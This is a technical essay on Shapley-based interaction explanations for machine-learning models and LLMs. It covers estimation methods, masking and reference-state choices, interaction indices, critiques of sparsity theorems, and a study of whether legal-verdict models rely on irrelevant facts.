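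Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors, often by several orders of magnitude, than the previous best methods, ProxySPEX for small budgets and KernelSHAP-IQ for large ones. These are errors in the estimated Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, so they can't be compared directly with the R² values above. As of May 2026, ProxySHAP looks like the better choice for estimating these interactions.

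Explanations can require far fewer model calls when the structure of the input is known beforehand. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) explains predictions about molecules with a surrogate whose connections follow the chemical bonds. With as few as 50 model calls, the surrogate's Shapley values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact ones. The method assumes that atoms interact mostly through their neighbours, whereas in the magazine example the relevant sentences were in different articles and nothing in the prompt's layout connected them.

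Most of these algorithms are available in shapiq, an open-source Python package for Shapley values and interactions that *shapiq* (2024) introduced. The package now includes SPEX and ProxySPEX, and ProxySPEX is the suggested method for large inputs. According to the page for the Berkeley group's original package, spectralexplain's *Spectral Explainer*, the shapiq versions are recommended because they are maintained more frequently.

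The documentation runs the algorithm of Kang and colleagues on a toy function of eight units with a budget of 384 calls, but eight units have only 256 possible masks, so it is simpler to try them all. For ProxySPEX, shapiq sets the maximum order to 2 by default. With that setting, an analysis of the magazine question would report interactions between pairs of sentences but no separate interaction among the three that the answer needs.

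## How masking and the choice of formula change the explanation

The results of an interaction analysis depend on the maximum order, on what replaces a masked unit in the model's input, and on the formula used to compute interactions from the model's outputs.

### What the model reads in place of a masked word

In the earlier example, "Her acting never fails to impress", deleting "never" leaves an ordinary complaint, but deleting "fails" leaves "Her acting never to impress", which isn't a sentence. A mask token keeps the gap visible, but a model that has learned to fill gaps may guess the missing word from the rest of the sentence. A substitute word can preserve the grammar, but it adds its own meaning. Replacing "never" with "always" makes the review a harsher complaint, while replacing it with "rarely" still leaves praise, so the measured effect of "never" could be large or close to zero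 depending on the substitute.

The analyst can also mask a word by replacing its internal representation with a fixed vector. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, define masking this way, with a baseline value for each unit. The analyst can set these values by hand or learn them by optimization. A learned vector may not match any word, so nobody can read the masked sentence and judge whether it makes sense. If the optimization rewards short lists of interactions, a short list is weaker evidence that the model is simple.

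All of these methods can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained on three numbers, the third of which is always the product of the other two. Masking the third number replaces it with another value, which almost always creates a combination that never occurs in the data. The model's output then depends on how it extrapolates. The paper also cites Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate illegally on real data but behave differently on the unnatural inputs that SHAP generates, so that SHAP's explanations make them look fair. Interactions computed from the same inputs could be just as misleading.

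How unnatural a masked input is depends on the units being masked. BERT-type models learn by filling gaps, but the gaps make up only about 15% of the text, and chat models such as Llama learn from text without gaps. A review with half its words masked is unlike the training text of either. Removing whole documents from a prompt leaves a much more natural input, because a search could easily have returned fewer documents. Interactions between documents are therefore probably safer to interpret than interactions between words.

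In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) measured how the choice of reference state affects Integrated Gradients, a method that scores each feature by following the model's output along a straight line from the reference state to the input. They tested whether they could use the scores to work out which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. An all-zeros reference state generally did worse than one that set every feature to its minimum, and both were often close to random guessing. They write that, without strong knowledge of the data and the model, nobody can know in advance which reference state is right. Their data were tables and images, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is for text.

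The reference state can reverse the sign of an interaction. Il Idrissi and colleagues use the model f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where both inputs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose their correlation is 0.5 and the input is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, which gives an output of 5. The first reference state replaces a missing input with 0. Then v is 2 with only x₁, 1 with only x₂ and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2.

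Now let v be the average output given the numbers that remain. Knowing x₁ = 2 makes a high x₂ likely, so v with only x₁ is 5. v is 2 with only x₂ and 0.5 with neither, so the interaction is 5 − 5 − 2 + 0.5 = −1.5. For the same model and input, the interaction is therefore synergy under one reference state and redundancy under the other.

One response to the problem of unnatural inputs is to average over plausible values, which for text would mean filling each gap with words that fit what remains. Kumar and colleagues object that an exact calculation needs a separate probability distribution for each of the 2ⁿ sets of units. In practice, researchers have to model these distributions, so the explanation depends on that second model too. The method can also credit a feature that the model does not use if that feature helps predict one that it does use. Some researchers want this, because it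 can reveal a proxy for a protected characteristic such as race, while others call it a paradox.

### What R² on random masks measures

Kang et al. and *ProxySPEX* both measure faithfulness on masks that keep each unit with probability one half. For the 128 sentences of the magazine example, such a mask keeps 64 sentences on average and almost always between 47 and 81. Only one mask in eight keeps all three relevant sentences. A test with 10,000 masks will practically never include one that keeps 115 or more sentences. A high R² therefore shows that the surrogate predicts the model well when about half of the prompt's content is missing, which doesn't happen in ordinary use.

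A surrogate can do very well on this test and still be badly wrong about the original prompt. Suppose each word in a ten-word review adds 0.1 to the score and the complete text adds another 1, so the full review scores 2. A surrogate with only the ten single-word effects predicts 1 for the full review. It is correct on the other 1,023 masks, so its R² is still 0.96.

Real models are probably less extreme, and there is some evidence that SPEX's surrogates are also useful near the original prompt. Kang and colleagues masked only the three to seven units that each method ranked as most influential. On inputs too long for the older interaction methods, masking the units SPEX chose changed the output more than masking those chosen by methods that score each unit separately.

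An analyst could also use masks that stay close to the original, for example by removing each unit with a probability of 5%. But interactions can be measured only when several units change together, and such a mask removes two given sentences at once in 1 case out of 400, and three in 1 out of 8,000. Estimating an interaction of order three would therefore take far more model calls than with uniform masks.

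### One function in three formulas

Suppose two documents, a and b, each state the answer to a question, so that v is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. The AND formula gives 1 for a, 1 for b and −1 for the pair. The four Fourier coefficients are 0.75 for the empty set and −0.25 for a, for b and for the pair. Li and Zhang define an OR interaction that describes the function with a single term. For a non-empty set S,

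$$I_{OR}(S)=-\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(N\setminus L)$$

where N is the set of all units and L runs over the subsets of S that are removed from the full input. For the pair this is −(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 1, and for each document alone it is 0. To recover v for a masked input, start from v with everything masked and add the OR interactions of all sets that have at least one member present.

Each formula gives its shortest list for a different kind of function:

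| v is 1 when | OR terms | AND terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b is present | pair 1 | a 1, b 1, pair −1 | empty set 0.75, a −0.25, b −0.25, pair −0.25 |
| a and b are present | a 1, b 1, pair −1 | pair 1 | empty set 0.25, a −0.25, b −0.25, pair 0.25 |
| exactly one is present | a −1, b −1, pair 2 | a 1, b 1, pair −2 | empty set 0.5, pair −0.5 |

The differences grow quickly with more units. If ten documents each state the answer, one OR term is enough, but the AND formula needs 1,023 terms and the Fourier formula 1,024. So sparsity depends on the formula as well as the model. The few dozen Fourier coefficients that SPEX finds for a film review don't show that a few dozen AND interactions would be enough, because a single Fourier coefficient for five words can turn into 32 AND interactions.

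How the weight is spread across orders also depends on the formula. The highest order is 2 throughout the table, but for "a or b" the OR formula puts all the weight on the pair, while the AND formula puts two thirds of it on single documents. Anyone who claims that a model relies mostly on low-order interactions has to say which formula they used.

The signs of the interactions can also change. For the made-up values of "never fails", the AND interactions are −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and 5 for the pair, while the OR interactions are 4 for "never", 3 for "fails" and −5 for the pair. Both lists reproduce all four values of v exactly. The sign for "never" differs because the AND formula starts with both words masked, where adding "never" lowers the score by 1, while the OR formula starts with both words present, where removing "never" lowers the score by 4.

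The formulas also use different parts of the model's behaviour. In a 1,000-word review, the AND interaction of two words compares the model's outputs on texts with two, one or no words left. Their OR interaction compares its outputs on the full review and on versions that lack one or both of the words. A Fourier coefficient averages over all masks, most of which keep about half the text. If the main worry is unnatural input, OR interactions of small sets have an advantage. Li and Zhang describe each output with a mixture of AND and OR interactions, chosen to keep the list of interactions short, so the analyst also chooses how to split the output between the two types.

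### What a maximum order leaves out

When an analyst sets a maximum order, the effects of any larger interactions have to go somewhere. Suppose v is 1 when three words are all present and 0 otherwise, and the list may contain only single words and pairs. The standard indices handle the missing trio differently:

| Index | Each word | Each pair | Total with all three words | Squared error over the eight masks |
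|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | 6.67 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1/4 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 0.125 |

(The last total includes a constant of 1/8 that Faith-Banzhaf assigns to the empty set. The error comes from adding up the scores of the words and pairs present and comparing the sum with v.)

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) compares these indices by their axioms, the rules each one obeys. All four indices satisfy linearity (adding two value functions adds their scores), symmetry (units that the model treats alike get equal scores) and dummy (a unit that never affects the output has no interactions). A fourth axiom, efficiency, requires the scores to add up to the change in output from the fully masked to the full input. For single units, only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms.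 For larger groups, many indices do, so each proposal needs a further axiom, and some give up efficiency.

The Shapley interaction index keeps a recursive rule. The score of a pair is the Shapley value of one unit when the other is always present, minus its value when the other is always absent. This gives each pair's score a clear meaning but sacrifices efficiency. An older index, the Banzhaf interaction index, follows the same rule and averages over all selections of the other units with equal weight. It isn't efficient either, but if an analyst joins two words into one phrase, the phrase's score is the sum of the two words' scores. Faith-Banzhaf shares this property, which is useful when the choice of units is somewhat arbitrary.

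Shapley-Taylor is efficient. Its scores below the maximum order are exact AND interactions, while those at the maximum order also include the effects of all larger groups. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the scores at the maximum order therefore mix effects of several orders, and that raising the maximum reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer. Tsai and colleagues object that the method favours the largest groups too heavily. Long texts pose another problem, because with a maximum order of 2, a word's own score is its effect when every other word is masked, which may have little to do with its role in the review.

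Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf use the scores that best predict v across masks. Faith-Shap must match v exactly on the full and fully masked inputs, and it weights the remaining masks as the Shapley value does. Faith-Banzhaf weights all masks equally, so it has the smallest squared error in the table, but its prediction for the full input is off by 1/8. Both give the single words negative scores, although no word in this function lowers the output. These negative scores only offset pair scores that are too high when two words are present.

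Faith-Banzhaf minimizes the same error that R² on uniform masks measures, which gives it an advantage over Shapley-based indices in the tests by Kang and colleagues. An analyst who cares most about the full output has reason to prefer Faith-Shap.

### Which criticisms of Shapley values apply to interactions

Listing all the interactions resolves several of Kumar and colleagues' objections to Shapley values. One example is a model that multiplies several independent numbers, each with an average of 0. If v is the average output given the known numbers, then v is 0 unless all the numbers are known. Every number therefore gets the same Shapley value, even if one is far larger than the rest. The complete list contains a single AND interaction among all the numbers, which accurately describes how the output depends on them.

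Another objection is that duplicating a feature changes the Shapley values of other features. Suppose features A and B are worth 1 each alone and 4 together, so each has a Shapley value of 2. If we add an exact copy of B as a third feature, C, and v is the average output given the known features, A's Shapley value rises to about 2.33, and B and C get about 0.83 each, although the predictions haven't changed. The AND interactions remain 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for the pair. The copy only adds interactions that include C, some of them negative because C repeats B. The existing interactions stay the same because knowing B already reveals C. With mask tokens, splitting one unit into two changes what the model reads, so the existing interactions can change too.

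They also borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton about beetles whose wings grow long at a certain temperature if they carry at least one of two mutations. People prefer to name the temperature as the cause, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Shapley values assign 2/3 of the credit to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation. The AND interactions are 1 for the temperature paired with each mutation and −1 for all three together. Every nonzero interaction includes the temperature, which shows that the wings don't grow long without it.

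Other objections to Shapley values apply equally to interactions. In the model f = 2 − (x − 1)², a person with x = 1 scores 2, while the average score is 0 if x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The feature's Shapley value is therefore 2, but raising x any further lowers the score. With a single feature, the AND interaction is also 2, so it is no better as advice on how to raise the score. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. A list of interactions is longer and includes negative corrections, so it is unlikely to be easier to understand.

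Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result about scores for single features. It covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the reference states. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

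The proof shows that a rich enough class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, contains a model for any combination of a feature's score and the output's response to small changes in that feature. The score also depends on how the model behaves near the reference state, so adjusting the model there can produce any score without changing its behaviour near the input. A model whose output rises with the feature can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls, and no test based only on the score can be guaranteed to tell them apart better than a coin toss.

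The result concerns what the scores guarantee, so the scores could still be useful for the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked 20 examples per network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all tests. LIME and plain gradients, which depend only on the model's behavior near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images.

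A complete list of interactions avoids part of this problem because it determines every value of v. The two "never fails" classifiers with equal Shapley values therefore have different lists. Limiting the list to a maximum order makes this less reliable, because many different value functions then share the same scores.

Even a complete list of interactions describes only how the model responds to masking. The theorem is for continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues write that the same proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. Masking gives each unit only two values, present or masked, while a word in a prompt could be any of thousands. Two models can therefore agree on all 64 masked versions of the review and still disagree about a version that says "rarely fails".

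*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, in functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, a Shapley value can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. A complete list of interactions can avoid this error if v averages the output over all possible values of the missing features. A set then guarantees a "yes" exactly when its v is 1, so the relevant features can be worked out from the list. They can't be worked out if v replaces the missing features with a single reference state, because the output for one replacement doesn't guarantee the output for the others.

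*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. Its main assumption is the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. A list of one model's interactions isn't a ranking, but it may not hold after retraining if equally good models rely on different features.

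Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that test it. They calculate that, if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs can show whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. The test would raise no false alarms and catch over 90% of the real effects. Other tests, such as the test of negation with "never disappoints", need far fewer runs.

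## The claim that a few AND and OR rules reproduce a model's scores

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where Li and Zhang developed the AND-OR formulas, makes the boldest claim about interactions, treating the large ones as "symbolic concepts" or "inference patterns" that a network has learned. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "It is raining cats and dogs!" A network may have an AND interaction among "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" that pushes its output towards the meaning of heavy rain, and masking any of the four words removes that push. The group supports its claim with a theorem about matching, a theorem about sparsity and a series of experiments, which differ greatly in strength as evidence.

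### The matching theorem

The AND-OR model writes the value function as a sum of rules:

$$v(T)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{\varnothing\neq S\subseteq T}I_{AND}(S)+\sum_{S\cap T\neq\varnothing}I_{OR}(S)$$

An AND rule applies when all its units are present, and an OR rule when at least one is. To find the effects, the analyst writes v as a sum of two parts, then applies the AND formula to one and the OR formula to the other. By the matching theorem, the equation holds exactly for all 2ⁿ masks, however the analyst splits v.

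The proof for the AND part takes a few lines. Put the definition of I(S) into the sum and collect all the terms that contain the same v(L):

$$\sum_{S\subseteq T}I(S)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}v(L)=\sum_{L\subseteq T}v(L)\sum_{m=0}^{|T|-|L|}\binom{|T|-|L|}{m}(-1)^m$$

The binomial coefficient counts the sets S that consist of L and m other units from T. The inner sum is the expansion of (1 − 1) to the power |T| − |L|, which is 1 when L = T and 0 otherwise, so only v(T) remains.

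With two units a and b, the four interactions are

- I(∅) = v(∅)
- I(a) = v(a) − v(∅)
- I(b) = v(b) − v(∅)
- I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅)

When we add them up, everything except v(a, b) cancels. For "never fails" the sum is 0 − 1 − 2 + 5 = 2, which equals v(a, b). The OR part follows from the same argument with kept and masked units swapped.

The proof holds for any numbers, whether or not they come from a neural network. For example, if the values for neither unit, a alone, b alone and both are arbitrarily set to 3, 1, 4 and 1, the interactions are 3, −2, 1 and −1, which add up to 1, the value for both. The interactions would match an untrained network or a table of random numbers just as well. The formula rewrites 2ⁿ numbers as 2ⁿ other numbers, so an exact match is no evidence about any particular network.

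Li and Zhang add that the AND formula is the only one that reproduces v on every mask from AND effects alone. The formula is also unique for the dice table, because the 2ⁿ equations determine the 2ⁿ unknowns. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the matching proof for LLMs, where it is still valid but just as uninformative.

The group makes a stronger statement under a similar name in some of its papers. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) presents as a theorem that a small number of large interactions can approximate the network's output on every masked board. The algebra above doesn't imply this, because the approximation requires sparsity, which the dice table lacks.

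### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, set out conditions under which they say interactions must be sparse. Let ū(m) be the average of v(T) − v(∅) over all masks that keep exactly m units. The conditions are:

- No interaction involves more than M units, where M is smaller than n.
- The average ū(m) never falls as m grows, so the model is on average more confident when it sees more of the input.
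- Confidence doesn't collapse under masking. For any m′ up to m, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)ᵖ ū(m), for some constant p. With p = 1, inputs with half their units masked keep at least half of the full score on average, and with p = 2 at least a quarter.

The argument starts from the sum of all interactions of order k, which they call A(k). A random mask that keeps m of n units keeps a given set of k units with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. So, for m of at least M,

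$$\bar u(m)=\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}A(k)$$

The conditions on confidence keep ū(m) between 0 and mᵖ ū(1). Ren and colleagues conclude that A(k) is of order nᵖ⁺ᵟ, where δ is a correction term whose ceiling itself depends on the interactions. They then bound R(k), the number of interactions of order k with a size of at least τ:

$$R(k)\le\frac{|A(k)|}{\tau\,|\eta(k)|}$$

Here η(k) is the share of the total effect left after positive and negative interactions cancel. If we ignore the other factors, nᵖ is about 36 for twenty units and p = 1.2, while there are 15,504 possible groups of five units.

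The weak point of the bound is η, because the conditions restrict averages, which depend only on net effects. Suppose ten words have 45 pair interactions, 23 equal to 1 and 22 equal to −1. Then A(2) is 1, as it would be with a single interaction equal to 1, but η is 1/45 and the bound allows all 45 interactions. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is much looser when effects nearly cancel, but they still call the interactions sparse as long as η isn't exponentially small.

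Another problem is that nobody can calculate η without first extracting the interactions. Dividing |A(k)| by |η(k)| gives the total size of the interactions of order k, so the inequality means only that if the sizes add up to 10, for example, at most ten of them can be 1 or more, which is true of any list of numbers. The theorem adds a limit on net effects, but concluding that the list of interactions is short also requires assuming that little cancels out.

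Some very sparse functions also fall outside the theorem. Suppose a model needs two particular documents out of ten to answer a question. The model then has exactly one AND interaction. No single document helps, so ū(1) is 0, while ū(2) is 1/45, and no value of p satisfies the condition on masking. The theorem's conditions are meant to be sufficient, not necessary, but it is awkward that they exclude a pure AND rule.

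Ren and colleagues list cases where sparsity fails. If a model recognizes the sky from any one of many blue patches, the AND formula needs a huge number of terms. If the output depends on whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd or even, every unit matters in every context. They call the second kind of task atypical of classification. That is reasonable for film reviews, but less so for an LLM that people also ask to count and calculate.

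### Which conditions hold for language models

Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on three LLMs from 2022 and 2023, which are small and old by current standards. They used 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, and cut each passage off so that the model had to predict the next word. They chose ten meaningful words in each passage as the units and left all other words in place.

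| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages where ū(m) never falls | 89.87% | 84.52% | 87.46% |
| Average p | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Average number of large interactions | 28.73 | 50.53 | 30.13 |
| Average theoretical bound | 197.84 | 293.20 | 184.23 |

An interaction counts as large if it has at least 5% of the strength of the strongest one. About 3 to 5% of the 1,022 candidates per passage were large. In a passage about the Carolina Panthers "avenging their elimination from a", OPT-1.3B predicted "playoff" with only eight large interactions. But the number of large interactions varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT-1.3B, nearly twice the average.

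The rising average may be less common than it looks, because the researchers discarded passages where the full text raised the model's confidence too little above the masked text, and the average is most likely to stall or fall on those passages. On the remaining passages that broke the rising-average condition, the models still had a mean of only 43 to 80 large interactions. So sparsity on these passages doesn't seem to depend on the condition that is supposed to explain it.

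The values of p ranged from about 0.9 to 1.5. A model that just adds up a score for each word would have p = 1, because its average output is proportional to the number of words kept. The measured values are therefore close to what a model with no joint effects would produce. They show that confidence declines gently as more words are masked, but they are not evidence of AND rules.

The limit on order is the hardest condition to assess. Ren and colleagues used ten words and M = 9 for the bound, which excludes only the interaction among all ten words. They also present charts for a few dozen passages in which the high-order interactions are close to zero. But those interactions come from a fit that removes "noise", and the counts in the table also rely on noise removal. The fit can adjust each of the model's outputs by up to 4% of the difference between the full and the fully masked score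 before the interactions are computed. A ten-word interaction adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so these adjustments can change it by up to 41 times that difference. They can change a five-word interaction by up to 1.28 times the difference.

Correcting for noise makes sense because random errors accumulate in high-order AND interactions. But a correction this powerful could also erase real high-order interactions.

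These tests also used only n = 10 words, so they can't show how the number of interactions grows with n, which is what the theorem is about. SPEX produces short lists for much longer inputs, but these don't show that growth either, because they consist of Fourier coefficients, not AND rules.

### How the fit chooses between AND and OR

The matching theorem holds for every way of splitting v, so it can't tell the analyst which split to use. Li and Zhang let an optimizer decide. For every mask T, the AND part gets half of v(T) plus an adjustable number γ(T), and the OR part gets the other half minus γ(T). The optimizer then chooses all 2ⁿ values of γ to minimize

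$$\sum_{S}|I_{AND}(S)|+\sum_{S}|I_{OR}(S)|$$

This resembles the penalty in LASSO and favours short lists of rules. When either of two documents is enough to answer a question, the function can be written as three AND terms, whose absolute values add up to 3, or as a single OR term with a value of 1. The optimizer therefore picks the OR rule, which is also how a person would describe the function.

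But the minimum isn't always unique, and the made-up values for "never fails" show why this matters. The plain AND list is −1, −2 and 5, with a total of 8. Two mixed lists have a total of 6, the lowest possible:

| Rule | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| "never" present | 0 | 1 |
| "fails" present | −1 | 0 |
| at least one present (OR) | −1 | −2 |
| both present (AND) | 4 | 3 |

Both lists reproduce all four scores. In list A "never" has no effect of its own, and in list B it makes the review more positive. Every blend of the two lists also has a total of 6. An optimizer's starting point determines which of these it returns.

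This happens with real models too. Chen and colleagues ran the fit twice on the same sentence and the same BERT sentiment model, changing only the initial values of γ. They compared the 100 strongest interactions from each run and found an overlap of only 21%. A single run would not have revealed this instability. The extracted rules are thus partly a product of the fit, and a rule should at least reappear in a second run before anyone claims that the model "uses" it.

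The procedure has remained in use. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* describe the same split and noise correction.

### Do the rules transfer to other inputs and other models?

Li and Zhang (2023), from the same group, acknowledge in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* that I(S) might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output. They argue that if interactions represent something a network has learned, the same ones should appear for different inputs and in different networks, and should push the output in a consistent direction.

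They tested this on small networks for tic-tac-toe boards, wifi signals, images and 3D models of motorbikes. None of the networks processed text. For the motorbikes, the units were eight to ten parts such as the light, the seat and the front wheel. The main results were:

- Each input had about 20 to 80 large interactions.
- For each category, a list of 30 to 100 frequent interactions usually covered more than 60 to 80% of the large ones for an input.
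- An interaction had the same sign in over 80% of the inputs where it was large, on average. The lowest possible value of this measure is 50%.
- Between 50 and 95% of one network's large interactions were also large in a second network trained for the same task, and the stronger ones transferred more often. For randomly chosen sets the figure was usually below 5%.

They also trained networks on data with random labels, and transfer between inputs fell. The matching theorem holds for those networks too, so measuring transfer can reveal a difference in what networks have learned that an exact match can't.

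Interactions transfer between inputs here because the inputs share their units. Every motorbike has a front wheel, but the third word of one sentence has nothing to do with the third word of the next. For models in general, Ren and colleagues argue that if the interactions didn't transfer, the number of patterns in the network would be "explosively large". That number may well be explosively large for an LLM with billions of parameters, since the sparsity theorem limits only the interactions for one input, not the total over all inputs.

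The overlap between networks is a real result, but random sets are a weak baseline. Interactions are calculated from outputs, so two networks that respond similarly to masked inputs will have similar interactions, even if they work differently inside. The overlap shows that the networks respond similarly when parts of the input are missing, but not that they share a mechanism.

Chen and colleagues extended the comparison to language models, pairing BERT-base with BERT-large on film reviews, and LLaMA with OPT-1.3B on predicting the next word in SQuAD passages. Because separate fits gave such different lists, they fitted both models of a pair together. For each set of units, the main penalty counts only the larger of the two models' interactions. If each model has one interaction of 3, the penalty is 3 when both are on the same set and 6 when they are on different sets. The fit also favors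 similar values of γ for the two models.

The joint fit found more shared interactions than separate fits did, though the interactions were slightly less sparse, and interactions among few words were more likely to be shared. Some increase is expected because the loss rewards sharing. The loss can create only limited agreement, since each model's list must still reproduce that model's own outputs to within a small error. But many lists meet that requirement, and the loss selects the ones that make the models look most alike. Running the same fit on two models trained for unrelated tasks would show how much sharing the loss produces by itself.

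Most of the evidence for LLMs concerns how well a short list of interactions reproduces the scores. *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled* (2023) reports that the error usually fell as the researchers used more interactions. It has to reach zero eventually, since the full list is exact. A more informative result comes from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), where the strongest 3 or 5% of interactions were enough to match an LLM's outputs on all masked inputs with little error. For ten words, that would mean using about 60 or 100 of the 2,046 possible AND and OR rules to approximate 1,024 outputs. A table of dice rolls can't be compressed like that, so this is evidence that the LLM's responses to masking have a simple structure.

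SPEX is tested by predicting outputs on masks it has never seen, but the AND-OR fit can't be tested this way because it uses every mask. Papers also differ in the threshold they set for a large interaction (5% of the strongest in most, 10% in the motorbike lists, 15% in the Go study), so their counts are hard to compare.

### From reproducing the scores to using the rules

The group's main defence is a version of Occam's razor. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) argues that if a few interactions explain the score, they are more likely to reflect the network's essential knowledge than to be a mathematical trick. Chen and colleagues add that interactions shared by several models are more faithful than those found in only one.

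Simplicity counts for something, because a short list that reproduces a thousand outputs captures a regularity in them. But a model that adds up ten word scores also has a short list, with ten entries and no combinations, so a short list alone isn't evidence of anything like a concept. And when the fit returns two equally good lists that differ on "never", we can't use Occam's razor to choose between them.

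The sparsity theorem doesn't help with this step, because it holds however a model computes its output and so can't be used to tell how the model does it. Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task, and explicitly not to the network's architecture, parameters or intermediate features. An earlier version, *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023), extends the result to AI models that aren't neural networks.

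That earlier version presents the theorem partly as a reply to Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box models after the fact. According to the paper, she doubted that the many features in black-box models could be explained as symbolic concepts. The reply works only if "symbolic concept" means a large term in a formula for the outputs. Ren and colleagues come close to saying this, since they set aside questions of cognition and ask only whether a small set of patterns can explain how the scores change. The evidence for short inputs is fairly good under that definition, but the experiments hardly bear on the claim if "concept" has its ordinary meaning of something the model represents and reasons with.

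Other experiments could test whether the model has something that works like an AND rule. One could look for a component of the network that responds only when "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" are all present. If disabling it removes that interaction but leaves the others alone, the model has something that works like the rule. Another experiment could use interactions from one set of prompts to predict the scores on new prompts. The list of frequent motorbike interactions comes closest to this, but Li and Zhang used it to count shared interactions, not to predict scores.

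The weaker reading is enough for some purposes. For example, the group has tried to find out whether a model's legal judgments depend on irrelevant details of a case. This only requires knowing which words affect the output together, not whether the model has a concept of them.

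## Legal judgments: correct verdicts that rest on irrelevant facts

Zhang's group used its AND-OR rules to check whether models that name the right criminal charge do so for the right reasons. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude that over half of the interactions behind correct verdicts are unreasonable or even incorrect justifications. If so, a test that only checks whether verdicts are correct would miss a serious problem.

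They tested two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and two legal models, SaulLM-7B for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese. They drew 100 random cases from each of five datasets, two English and three Chinese. Two lawyers with over ten years of experience picked ten informative phrases per case as the units, and the rest of the text stayed in place. To mask a phrase, they replaced it with learned vectors.

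The prompt consists of the facts, a question about what crime the defendant committed, an instruction to give the charge "in one word", and the closing words "The specific charge is". The value function is the log-odds of the correct charge, summed over its tokens.

A panel of 16 legal experts and volunteers then labelled each phrase by majority vote. Relevant phrases state the direct reason for the verdict. Irrelevant phrases give background, such as the time of day or someone's mood. Forbidden phrases state facts that could mislead, usually because they describe what another person did.

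### The reliable share

The reliable share is the part of the total interaction strength that agrees with these labels:

$$s=\frac{\sum_S|R_{AND}(S)|+\sum_S|R_{OR}(S)|}{\sum_S|I_{AND}(S)|+\sum_S|I_{OR}(S)|}$$

R is the reliable part of an interaction, and the sums include only large interactions. An AND interaction is fully reliable if it includes at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden phrase, and fully unreliable otherwise. An OR interaction is split equally among its phrases, and the portions for relevant phrases count as reliable. Since s measures the reliable share of total interaction strength, a value below 50% doesn't mean that most of the interactions are unreliable.

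In the main example, Andy and Bob deceive Charlie, and the three argue. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, injuring him slightly. Bob hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. SaulLM's verdict on Andy was "Assault" and BAI-Law's was "Intentional Injury", which are both correct under the laws of the two countries.

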